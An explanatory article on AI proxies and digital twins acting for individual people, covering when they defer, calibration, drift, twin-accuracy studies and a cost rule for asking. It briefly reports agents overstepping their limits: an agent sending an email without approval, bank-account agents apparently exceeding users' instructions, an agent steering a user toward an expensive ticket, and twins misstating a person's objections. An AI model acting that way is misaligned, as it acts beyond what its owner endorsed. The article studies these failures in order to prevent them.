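# How AI proxies for individual people know when to defer, and how drift from the person is detected

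## What is an AI proxy for a person, and what does it mean for it to defer?

An AI proxy is an AI model that answers, chooses or acts in the name of one particular person. Suppose one manages the mail and calendar of a woman in Lisbon. At one in the morning, while she is asleep, an organiser in San Francisco offers her a place on a conference panel and wants an answer within two hours. The proxy has two years of her correspondence, which shows that she usually accepts such invitations but complained about the last panel for a week. It could accept, decline, ask the organiser for more time, or ring her phone and wake her. Its choice depends on its estimate of what she would say and on how reliable that estimate is. If the estimate is unreliable, the proxy can defer, which means leaving the decision to her or to someone entitled to decide for her.

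This case shows two problems that research on AI proxies has to deal with. First, the model needs a way to detect when it can't predict her answer well enough to give one for her. Second, that method may stop working. Over a year, she might change jobs or the company behind the model might update it, and the proxy might stop answering as she would, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Proxies in use in 2026

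Personal agents are programs that run errands through a person's accounts. Meta released one called Muse in September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set one up within a month and a half, according to Meta's figures in KIOS's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that sends email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates, and keeps working after its owner closes the app. Google's Gemini Spark does similar work across Gmail, Calendar and Drive (Shivam, *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*). *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds Grok Bot, OpenAI's dots, and Cue, whose agents have their own email, phone, computer and wallet. People with some technical skill run the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent on their own machines. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) mentions a freelancer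 whose agent watches client email while he sleeps, which is nearly the same as the Lisbon case.

AI doubles talk to others on behalf of people who are too busy to do it themselves. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained one on his interviews, writing and internal messages, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky sends people who want his advice to Lennybot, which holds about 100 conversations a day. Mark Zuckerberg is helping to train an animated version of himself to talk to Meta's staff, The Straits Times' *The CEO chatbot era is coming* reports. Doubles like these mostly give advice, but in IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*, Mark Thomas, president of the IT governance firm Escoute Consulting, describes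 executive twins that have their own decision rights and must pass a decision to a human once it exceeds a set threshold.

In research on surveys and choices, a digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and answers as that person would. *Habermolt* (2026) uses a broader definition that also includes models of whole populations. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped build agents to represent their preferences. The researchers planned to compare each agent's survey answers with the participant's own replies to a follow-up survey, then have the same agent trade in a simulation of neighbours buying and selling surplus solar power.

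An agent told to book a particular flight can book it without predicting anything about its owner, but one that has to choose between flights must predict which its owner would want. Most instructions leave some choice open. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects its models to fill in missing details during agentic work while carefully controlling real-world side effects. How far a proxy should act on such predictions is disputed. *From Role to Person* (2026) proposes "twin agents" that represent an absent colleague's views and way of reasoning at work, but holds that they should never impersonate the colleague or commit to actions on the colleague's behalf. Thomas's twins break that rule by design, because they have decision rights.

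### Deferring by rule

Personal agents already defer, mostly according to the kind of action. Meta's Muse checks with its owner before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and the owner chooses which apps it can reach. Meta's executives say in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that it does not check everything because people who have to approve every small action start approving reflexively. This seems to be roughly what people want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), an online survey of 289 US adults across 45 scenarios, found a preference in its open-ended answers for letting AI do large parts of a task while a human keeps oversight, approval or the final decision.

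The rules do not always hold. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes how the agent Instinct sent a reply to a PR representative without his approval while he was still working on it. This was one email from one user, and it caused no harm. HotNews.ro's *Noua promisiune a industriei AI riscă să aducă și mai mult haos* reports that Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have begun to restrict agents' access to customer accounts after activity that looked suspicious. Some agents appeared to exceed their users' instructions, and a bank cannot easily tell a transaction the customer asked for from one that resulted from the agent's misunderstanding.

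Even a rule that the proxy never breaks sorts decisions only by type and ignores how well the proxy knows the person. An agent with permission to answer invitations can accept the panel even if it has no idea what she thinks of panels. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, call this an authorization gap, in which the proxy stays within a broad permission but exceeds what the person would have endorsed in context. The same rule also makes the agent ask when it doesn't need to, such as about an email that its owner dictated word for word. Having the proxy defer when it is uncertain addresses both problems, provided that its uncertainty estimate is reasonably accurate.

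A proxy can defer to someone other than the person it represents. Wu and colleagues imagine a project manager's proxy that learns of a defect serious enough to block a software release. It may postpone the internal launch, but it must defer to the people with authority on whether to waive the engineers' objection or revise what the sales team promised a customer. In medicine, the person may be unable to answer. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explored an AI proxy for advance care planning, in which people decide how doctors should treat them if they can no longer speak for themselves. One participant wanted the AI to make its suggestion without emotion and a human to decide.

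### What the proxy is trying to get right

Whether the proxy answered correctly about the panel depends on its target, which could be at least three things. It could be her present choice, the answer she would give if the phone woke her now. It could be her considered choice, the one she would endorse on reflection, with her calendar open. Or it could be her interest, meaning whatever in fact serves her best. Half asleep, she might say yes as she always does, then wish over breakfast that she had said no. Yet saying yes might still be in her interest, because the panel could lead to a job she would love.

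A person's present choice and considered choice can differ in ordinary use. KIOS reports that agents can advise users to skip the morning latte and stay under a weekly budget for treats. The latte is the present choice, and the budget is the considered choice if the user set it with some thought. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, asked Muse to clear out old emails, and it found that some shirts he had bought were now on sale for less. He used wording from Muse to get a refund of $54.11. He says he would never have thought of it, so an agent that only predicted his behaviour would not have sought the refund.

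A proxy that aims at the person's interest can also fail to serve it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested agents in a mock-up of a personal assistant, with a realistic database and inbox, under fourteen conditions that varied how much the agent could learn about the user. In one example, the agent found three emails about finance, inferred that the user would be willing to pay more, and recommended a $601 business-class ticket over a $91 one. Nobody had told it the user's net worth or instructed it to consider wealth. More broadly, the paper found that agents can fail in this way even when prompted to act in the user's best interest. Willingness to pay is at most a clue to what someone would choose now, and it doesn't show that the more expensive seat is better for them.

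Most experiments compare the proxy's choice with the person's present choice, because the experimenter can ask the person the same question and score the proxy against the reply. The experimenter has no such reply for what the person would endorse after long reflection, let alone for what is good for them. In a typical experiment, from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), real people chose between lotteries. One AI agent received a subject's 13 earlier choices, and another received a prompt in which the subject described their preferences. Both then had to choose for the subject in new lotteries. About half of the subjects conveyed their preferences better through choices and a quarter through the prompt, while the method made no difference for the remaining quarter.

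Scoring a proxy against a person's present choices gives it full marks for copying habits that the person is trying to break. Past behaviour is also a skewed record of what someone values. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a hypothetical designer, Maya, whose AI twin learns from workplace emails that she wrote under hierarchy and time pressure. The twin commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly, yet it might do quite well on a test of what she usually writes.

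### What an unsure proxy can do

Deferral sounds like one half of a two-way switch, but a proxy has more than two settings. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, set out a range of responses for home assistants, in a paper that proposes a direction and contains no experiment. Applied to the panel, with small changes, the range looks like this:

- act: accept the place;
- act reversibly: accept provisionally, and say that she will confirm by noon;
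- suggest: draft an acceptance and leave it for her to send;
- ask: ring her and put the question;
- wait: hold off for an hour, in case she wakes or the organiser sends more details;
- do nothing: leave the message in the inbox with the others.

Suggesting and asking leave the decision with her, as does waiting while the offer stays open. Here the place goes to someone else after two hours, so doing nothing, though it seems the most modest course, has the effect of refusing without her having decided to. The draft acceptance has the same effect if she doesn't read it until seven. Which responses count as deferral therefore depends on the deadline as well as on the proxy.

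An agent can do much of a task before handing a decision to the user. A reporter for Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* asked Dots to cancel several subscriptions but leave the final click to her. The agent loaded the right pages, notified her, and finished the job after she clicked. Wu and colleagues suggest the same order when a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting. The agent should first look for a later departure, and bring the conflict to the user only if neither appointment can move.

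An and colleagues also argue that two predictions with the same probability can call for different responses. An assistant that has often seen someone dim the lights in a given situation might just dim them. If it has only other users' habits to go on, it should suggest the change. Whether the proxy should ask the person depends largely on whether it lacks data about them or they are simply changeable, because asking helps only with a lack of data.

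### Confidence and calibration

A proxy's confidence is the probability it assigns to its choice being the one the person would make. A proxy is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that choices made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. As an example with invented figures, suppose the proxy in Lisbon answers ten invitations without sending anything, while its owner answers the same ten without seeing its answers.

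| Invitation | Proxy's choice | Confidence | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly project meeting | accept | 80% | accept |
| Sales webinar | decline | 80% | decline |
| Lunch with a former colleague | accept | 80% | accept |
| Product demonstration | decline | 80% | decline |
| Friday drinks | accept | 80% | decline |
| Conference panel | accept | 60% | accept |
| Podcast interview | decline | 60% | accept |
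| Alumni dinner | accept | 60% | accept |
| Fundraising committee | decline | 60% | decline |
| Weekend workshop | accept | 60% | decline |

When the proxy was 80% confident, it matched her on four invitations out of five, and when it was 60% confident, it matched her on three out of five. These rates equal its stated confidence, so it is calibrated on this record, though ten decisions are far too few to judge a real proxy because luck alone moves the count by one or two. Calibration is separate from accuracy, and with seven matches in ten this proxy is not especially accurate. A proxy that tossed a coin over every invitation and reported 50% confidence would also be calibrated, but it would be useless.

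Calibration makes a simple rule for deferring workable. The proxy acts when its confidence is at least 80% and asks otherwise. Under this rule, it answers five invitations itself, gets the Friday drinks wrong, and asks her about the other five. Without the rule, it would have sent three wrong answers.

### Two ways to go wrong over time

Calibration drift is a change over time in how well the proxy's confidence matches how often it is right. Behavioural divergence is a growing difference between the proxy's choices and the person's in the same situations. Either can happen without the other. Two continuations of the example show this, each with the same rule and ten invitations.

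| | Matches with her choices | Average confidence | Questions to her | Wrong answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 of 10 | 70% | 5 | 1 |
| Divergence, no calibration drift | 6 of 10 | 60% | 10 | 0 |
| Calibration drift, no divergence | 7 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 3 |

In the case of divergence alone, she has changed jobs and become choosier. The proxy agrees with her less often, but it also accounts for her recent answers being harder to predict, and assigns 60% confidence to each of its ten choices. Six are right, so its confidence still matches its accuracy, and the rule sends every invitation to her. The proxy is less useful and interrupts her more often, but no wrong answer goes out in her name.

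Suppose only the proxy's calibration drifts. She hasn't changed, and the proxy still makes the same choices, but an update to the underlying model has raised its confidence to 90% on every invitation, including those where it used to report 60%. The rule now lets it act on all ten, so it sends three wrong answers instead of one and no longer asks her the questions that might have alerted her.

Comparing only the choices would miss this, because the proxy matches her on seven out of ten both before and after the update. A test that compared only the proxy's confidence with its rate of correct answers would pass the proxy that had diverged, because both are 60%. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore list calibration and temporal drift as separate things to test in high-risk systems.

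The two will often occur together. A fixed snapshot goes stale as the person changes, as Bonagiri and colleagues point out, and nothing in the snapshot would lower its confidence as that happens. A proxy that keeps learning has a different weakness, because it may learn partly from its own output. If Maya's twin predicts that she prefers conciliatory language and rewrites her replies accordingly, those replies can become part of the data about her, and the twin's predictions will then match a record that it partly wrote. To check whether the predictions still match Maya's preferences, someone has to compare them with choices she made without the twin.

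## How well can a model predict what one person would choose?

Researchers have compared models' predictions with the independent answers of several thousand people, mostly through surveys. On questions with a few fixed options, the best digital twins in these studies get about a quarter of a person's answers wrong. On some other kinds of question, giving the model hundreds of facts about the person barely improves its predictions. A proxy has to avoid these errors by deferring to the person.

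### Interviews with a thousand people

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Park, Zou and colleagues (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). They recruited 1,052 US adults, chosen to resemble the national population, and had an AI interview each of them for two hours about their lives and their views on current issues. To make a twin of each person, they put the full interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. The twin and the person then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The twins picked the person's option 68.85% of the time. With 3.7 options per question on average, random answers would have matched about 27% of the time.

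When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answer 81.25% of the time. This is their test-retest agreement. Normalised accuracy is the twin's agreement with the person divided by the person's test-retest agreement. Here it is 68.85% ÷ 81.25%, or about 0.85. The division accounts for people's inconsistency, because even a very good twin will miss some answers if the person changes one in five within two weeks.

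The researchers have since revised the paper and given it a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The current figures for the General Social Survey are these:

| Source of the answers | Match with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Model given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given survey answers | 69.3% |
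| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The fine-tuned model had an advantage that a working proxy will often lack, because it was trained on other people's answers to the test questions. A proxy replying to the San Francisco organiser's invitation, for example, would not have been trained on a thousand other people's replies to it.

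Participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger or trust a stranger with. In the first version of the paper, twins built from interviews predicted these choices no better, on average, than twins built from demographic details. The revision also found that richer data improved predictions of personality but not of choices with money at stake. This weakness is more worrying than the survey errors for a proxy that can spend its owner's money.

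### What normalised accuracy leaves out

The twins in the first version gave a different answer from the person on 31% of the questions. Their normalised accuracy was 0.85, but anyone who relied on their answers would have faced an error rate of 31%, not 15%.

Even random answers would also score about 0.33 on this scale, and twins that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. Subtracting the matches expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator lowers the interview twins' score from 0.85 to 0.77. The demographic twins are a better baseline for judging what personal data adds. In the current version, their accuracy is 19.1 percentage points below the participants' own consistency. Twins given the interview close 9 points of that gap, and twins given both the interview and the survey close 12.4.

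Normalised accuracy can exceed 1.0. Suppose a woman accepts dinner invitations eight times in ten, and her refusals can't be predicted from the invitations. If she answers the same invitation twice, her answers agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A proxy that always predicts "accept" is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.18. A proxy that scored exactly 1.0 would match her only 68% of the time, although 80% is possible.

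The ratio also doesn't show which questions the twin got wrong. A twin that errs mainly where the person wavers can get the same score as one that errs where the person gives the same answer every time. The second twin is the more dangerous proxy because it gives answers the person would firmly reject. Its errors are also the ones that more knowledge of the person could remove.

### Does a twin capture the person or the group?

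*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) is the largest public dataset for testing this. It holds the answers of 2,058 US participants to about 500 questions on their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences, including replications of well-known behavioural experiments. Each participant spent about two and a half hours answering over four waves. The first digital twins built from these data used GPT-4.1-mini, which received all of a person's answers except those to the task it had to predict. They averaged 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the test-retest benchmark, according to the summary in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

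That figure isn't comparable with the General Social Survey results, because the measure gives credit for near misses. It divides the distance between the predicted and actual answers by the length of the scale, then subtracts the result from one. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.83.

The original test also had no comparison with twins given only a person's demographics. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng, Gui and colleagues including Toubia, makes that comparison. The team invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share an article. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, using different amounts of that person's data.

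| Data given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person achieved almost nine tenths of the gain over random answers (0.105 out of 0.119). The difference between the full twins and the demographic twins was not statistically significant.

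The correlations, which measure whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers, look somewhat better for the twins. Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point off, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. That order is useful to a market researcher, but a proxy acting only for the person who would have said 4 is no more accurate with a 5 than with a 3.

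The full twins' answers were also closer to the answers the model gave without any personal data than to those of the people they stood for. On scales from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.175 from the model's default answers and 0.252 from the people's answers. They were closest to the demographic twins' answers, with an average difference of 0.132. Besides GPT-4.1, the team tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original data, but no configuration raised the average correlation above 0.232.

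Wang and colleagues found a starker case of twins matching how a group behaves without predicting how individuals differ within it. They reanalysed 12 experiments from Toubia's dataset, each of which compared people in two conditions. In the framing experiment, people chose differently depending on whether the same options were described as gains or losses. The twins' choices shifted by a similar amount (a standardised effect of 0.94, against 0.76 for people). But a twin's answer barely helped predict how its own person differed from others who had read the same description.

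They measured this by subtracting the average for each condition from every answer, then correlating what was left:

ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T])

Here Y is the person's answer, Ŷ is the twin's, and T is the condition. For framing, ρ was 0.003, and the median over the experiments was 0.028. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling a set of twins' answers at random among the twins would leave the group's averages unchanged. A researcher who wanted only the average effect would not notice that every person now had someone else's twin.

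To check whether the personal data in the earlier experiments had too little to do with the questions, Wang and colleagues added a survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other and guessed how the other side would rate them, so that a person's party bore directly on the answers. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average ρ of 0.222, higher than in most of the earlier experiments. Squaring ρ shows that the predictions account for only about 5% of the remaining differences between people.

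None of this fits easily with Park and colleagues' results, in which adding an interview raised a demographic twin's accuracy by nine points. Peng and colleagues object that the interview data aren't public and that outsiders can't tell how much the transcripts overlap with the test questions. Park and colleagues say the interview shares themes with some survey questions but doesn't include the questions themselves. Giving credit for near misses also makes the difference between good and bad twins look smaller. The subject of the questions probably matters too, since a two-hour interview about someone's life and politics is more relevant to a survey of social attitudes than a personality test is to questions about hiring algorithms.

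Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, provide some support for this explanation. On 17 tasks from Toubia's dataset, their models' average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations between people and twins on single questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. The models predicted personality better when they had relevant data. Twins given only the answers most closely related to personality did nearly as well as twins given everything, while twins given only demographic details did worse.

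The person's earlier answers to the same kind of question can also be recorded and used as data. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, using ratings from 301 young adult smokers who had each scored ten messages meant to help them quit. The models were given a personal profile and seven of the ten ratings, then predicted the other three on a five-point scale. The best of these digital twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what the smokers were rating. Without the person's past ratings, the same kinds of model were right at most 39% of the time, even when given 23 facts about the person.

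Individual data did improve the predictions, though some of the improvement may come from learning how generously each person rates. The study's two conventional statistical models did not receive the past ratings, so the comparison doesn't show that a language model was needed to use them. Even the best twins gave the wrong rating about half the time.

Twins seem to capture the individual mainly where they have that person's answers to similar questions, and elsewhere they rely on group patterns or the model's defaults. The proxy in Lisbon has two years of correspondence about invitations, which should help with the conference panel but is much weaker evidence about whether she would lend money to a cousin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) argues that no set of inputs fully captures a person and that a twin only has to be close enough to be useful. Errors about individuals may cancel out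 in a survey, but if a proxy declines an invitation she would have accepted, an opposite error about someone else doesn't correct it.

### Why averages conceal unusual people

Suppose a hundred people receive the same dinner invitation and ninety accept. A model that predicts "accept" for everyone with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated across the group. But the ten who decline never go to such dinners, and the model is wrong about them every time, still with 90% confidence. If it asks only when its confidence is below 80%, it will never ask them. A proxy's confidence therefore has to be calibrated for the one person it serves, and none of the averages above can show whether it is.

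Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked for this pattern in real data. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had each model fill in a 60-question personality test as the user would. GPT-4's scores for openness to experience, on a scale from 1 to 5, were off by 0.50 on average, which beats the 0.68 from drawing a score at random from the general population's distribution. The researchers then split the users by their true scores:

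| Users' true openness | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

GPT-4 was very good on open people, who were common in this sample (the median score was 4.25), but worse than the random draw on the least open quarter. Another model, Gemma, had a low average error whether it read the posts (0.49) or not (0.47). The sample is small and the models are old, so the exact errors may not carry over to newer systems.

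The tendency to pull unusual people towards the middle also appears with newer models and other data. On every task in Zhang and Ma's study, models predicted answers that were too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Better data narrows such gaps in accuracy but doesn't close them. In the first version of Park and colleagues' experiment, accuracy differed by 12.35 percentage points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted political groups when the model was given demographic details, and by 7.85 points when it was given interviews.

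Twins sometimes miss even common choices. In one scenario in Toubia's dataset, people choose whether to accept a vaccine, and roughly 45% typically refuse. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for five models' twins. A proxy built this way would have accepted the vaccine for most of the people who would have refused it. Peng and colleagues describe a broader tendency for twins to answer as a well-informed, rational agent would. Park and colleagues found that neither rich personal data nor fine-tuning reduced this tendency in the economic games.

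These errors are hard for other people to spot because the answers look sensible. An organiser who receives a polite acceptance has no reason to suspect that the woman in Lisbon would have refused.

### Speaking for one person in a group

Matching a person's answers is a strict test, and it may be the wrong one for some purposes. A proxy that words an objection differently from its owner but gets the same result has arguably done its job. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, defines a good representative by this standard. It compares the outcome a group reaches when the real person takes part with the outcome when the representative takes their place. If the participants' expected payoffs are the same, the representative counts as equivalent to the person. The full definition uses the largest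 difference in payoff across a whole class of decision procedures, so that a representative can't pass by matching the person under just one of them.

The experiment tested one procedure, using data from 2,290 people in the UK. In groups of three to five, participants wrote opinions on a political question, and a mediator model drafted a statement that they might all accept. Each participant criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the criticism in a participant's place. The models received the question, the participant's opinion and the draft, and sometimes other information about the participant. The researchers tested them on people and questions that were not in the training data.

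Replacing one participant's criticism, or everyone's, with criticism from the fine-tuned models reduced payoffs little or not at all, whereas using the same models without fine-tuning made the outcomes clearly worse. But the payoffs came from another model's predictions of how far each participant would agree with the final statement, and a second language model acted as an additional judge. No participant judged the criticism written in their name. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the firmest test. They say they intend these representatives for simulations and do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability in decisions.

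A measure of outcomes can miss the unusual person altogether. When the researchers replaced only one participant's criticism, the judge model rated the final statements about equally, whichever representative had written the replacement. They think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms. A representative could then leave out a lone dissenter's objection without lowering its score much. In one example, a participant wanted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller fine-tuned model simply endorsed the draft, while the larger one kept the objection.

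Reaching the same outcome the person would have reached is therefore too weak a standard for a proxy that represents them in a negotiation or a committee. The person may want their objection on record even if it doesn't change the result.

### What the studies measured about confidence

The main results of these studies score only the answers, so a wrong answer counts the same whether the twin was 95% or 35% sure of it. Han and colleagues came closest to measuring the kind of confidence needed to decide when to defer. They asked the models how likely each of the five ratings was and used the replies to choose a final rating, but they caution that the numbers are not calibrated probabilities. The prompt also left out the person's past ratings, so the replies don't show how sure the better-informed twins were.

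Jarrett and colleagues measured the probability that their models gave to the exact words of a participant's criticism, and fine-tuning raised it. But a person can make the same objection in many ways, so this probability can be low even if the model gives a high probability to the objection itself.

Wang and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean correcting a model's average with a sample of human answers. On the survey of Democrats and Republicans, using 500 human answers reduced GPT-4.1-mini's average deviation from the human results from about 47 points to 3.5. This improves the estimate for the group but doesn't identify the individuals for whom the prediction was wrong.

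Consistent answers can't replace a measure of confidence, because a model can repeat the same error. Di Cursi and colleagues repeated their tests with the models' randomness set to the minimum and got nearly identical answers each time, including answers that were more than a point off for the least open users.

How much deferral could help depends on this missing measurement. Suppose a proxy matches its person on 72.8% of questions, the best result Park and colleagues obtained without fine-tuning, and defers to the person on about 27 of every 100 questions. If its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, it would defer on the questions it was going to get wrong and give almost no wrong answers. If its confidence carried no information, it would defer on a random 27, and about 20 of the 73 answers it gave would still be wrong.

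## When is asking the person better than acting for them?

A proxy should ask when its mistakes would cost the person more, on average, than the interruption would. Let p be the proxy's confidence, L the loss to the person if it does something they would not have chosen, c the cost of interrupting them, and e the chance that their answer is itself mistaken. If the proxy acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the person pays c for certain, and with probability e the proxy carries out a mistaken answer, which also costs L. Acting is better when

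(1 − p)L < c + eL

or, solved for the confidence, when

p > 1 − e − c/L

Suppose an interruption costs the woman in Lisbon 2 euros' worth of attention and she gives a mistaken answer one time in fifty, so that c = 2 and e = 0.02. The threshold then depends on what a wrong act would cost her:

| Decision | Loss if wrong (L) | Act if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a sales webinar | 4 | 0.48 |
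| Accepting a dinner | 40 | 0.93 |
| Booking a flight | 400 | 0.975 |

For the webinar, the proxy never needs to ask, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%. For the flight, it should ask unless it is almost certain. Higher stakes would barely raise the threshold further, because it can't exceed 1 − e, or 0.98, the level above which the proxy is more reliable than she is.

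The fixed 80% threshold in the earlier invitation example is right only for decisions where L is about 11. If the proxy used it for every decision, it would ask about webinars unnecessarily and book flights without asking when it should have asked. The best twins in the survey studies matched people's answers on about three questions in four. A proxy with 75% confidence in every choice should act alone only when a mistake would cost less than about 9 euros.

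The value of e depends on which choice the proxy is trying to match. If it is her present choice, her answer can be wrong only through a slip or a misunderstanding. If it is her considered choice, e is the chance that she will regret the answer. The value of e also depends on how often the proxy asks, because frequent requests can lead to reflexive approval. If she approves whatever the proxy suggests, she is wrong exactly when the proxy is, so e equals 1 − p and asking incurs c without correcting any errors.

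### Reversible acts and deadlines

A mistake costs less if she can undo it. Suppose she has a 90% chance of noticing a wrong flight booking in time, and cancelling costs 10 euros. The expected loss falls from 400 to 49 euros (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 400), and the threshold falls from 0.975 to about 0.94. This requires the proxy to tell her about the booking.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also argue for stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. They add that when success is a matter of preference, a human typically has to specify what counts as good. Such tasks have a lower p in the rule above, even if L is small.

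Waiting for an answer can be costly too. In the case of the conference panel, suppose the proxy is 70% confident that she would accept, and that a wrong answer either way would cost her 400. Ringing her at one in the morning costs 20. She picks up half the time, and when half asleep she gives a mistaken answer 15% of the time. The organiser has a 60% chance of agreeing to wait until noon, when asking her would cost the usual 2 and she would be wrong only 2% of the time. These invented figures give the following expected losses:

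| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Send a message that she won't read until seven | 280 |
| Accept | 120 |
| Ring her, and accept if she doesn't pick up | 110 |
| Ask the organiser to wait, and ring her if the answer is no | 50 |

The message is the worst response because it amounts to declining. Ringing is only slightly better than accepting. The best response is to try to get more time, an option that is missing if the only choices are acting and asking.

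### Answers that help with later decisions

The rule so far leaves out how her answer could improve later decisions. Suppose the proxy is 90% sure that she would decline a sales webinar. Declining has an expected loss of 0.40, while asking has a loss of 2.08, so under this rule it should decline. But if it asks whether she ever wants sales webinars, her reply might raise its accuracy on later ones from 90% to 98%. That would reduce the expected loss by 0.32 per webinar, so asking would give the lower total loss after six more invitations.

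This saving is part of the question's value of information, which is how much better her decisions would turn out, on average, if the proxy knew the answer. If V is the answer's value for later decisions, the proxy should act without asking only when (1 − p)L is less than c + eL − V. V is small if she often changes her mind about webinars, because her reply about one is then a poor guide to the next. It is also small for a one-off decision.

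A proxy can estimate the value of a question before asking it. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Dong and colleagues in which the agent assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. The agent then drafts several questions, simulates the user's replies, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

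Kiyani and colleagues estimate the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. They prove that seeking help whenever this probability exceeds a threshold minimizes requests for a given rate of missed opportunities, which are cases where the agent acts alone although help would have improved the result. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a request, because the agent may be unsure between two hotels that would suit the user equally well.

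An agent that acts alone never finds out whether help would have improved the result. So Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm seeks help on a small random share of the decisions that fall below the threshold, and uses the results to adjust the threshold. They tested it on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, using the older models Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. In all twelve combinations of task and model, the version that learned from the text of each request which cases needed help sought help less often than the model did on its own, with about the same rate of missed opportunities. But the help in these benchmark tasks was supplied information or a stronger solver, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a real person's preferences.

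The algorithm also has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee requires more data than one person is likely to provide. Suppose the agent asks for help on a random 10% of the decisions below the threshold. It would take about 35,000 decisions where help would have been useful to guarantee, with 95% certainty, that the error rate is no more than 10 percentage points above its target. This is a worst-case figure, and the error rates in the experiments settled near their targets much sooner.

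### Where the rule comes from

If e is zero, the rule reduces to one that C. K. Chow derived for systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. In Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, and the system answers only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. Chow's c corresponds to c/L here. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for rejection vary from case to case. A proxy needs this because interrupting someone is worse at one in the morning than at noon.

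With a rejection cost of 0.2, the system only needs to determine whether the probability is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But a proxy's decisions vary in their stakes, so its confidence has to be reliable at many thresholds.

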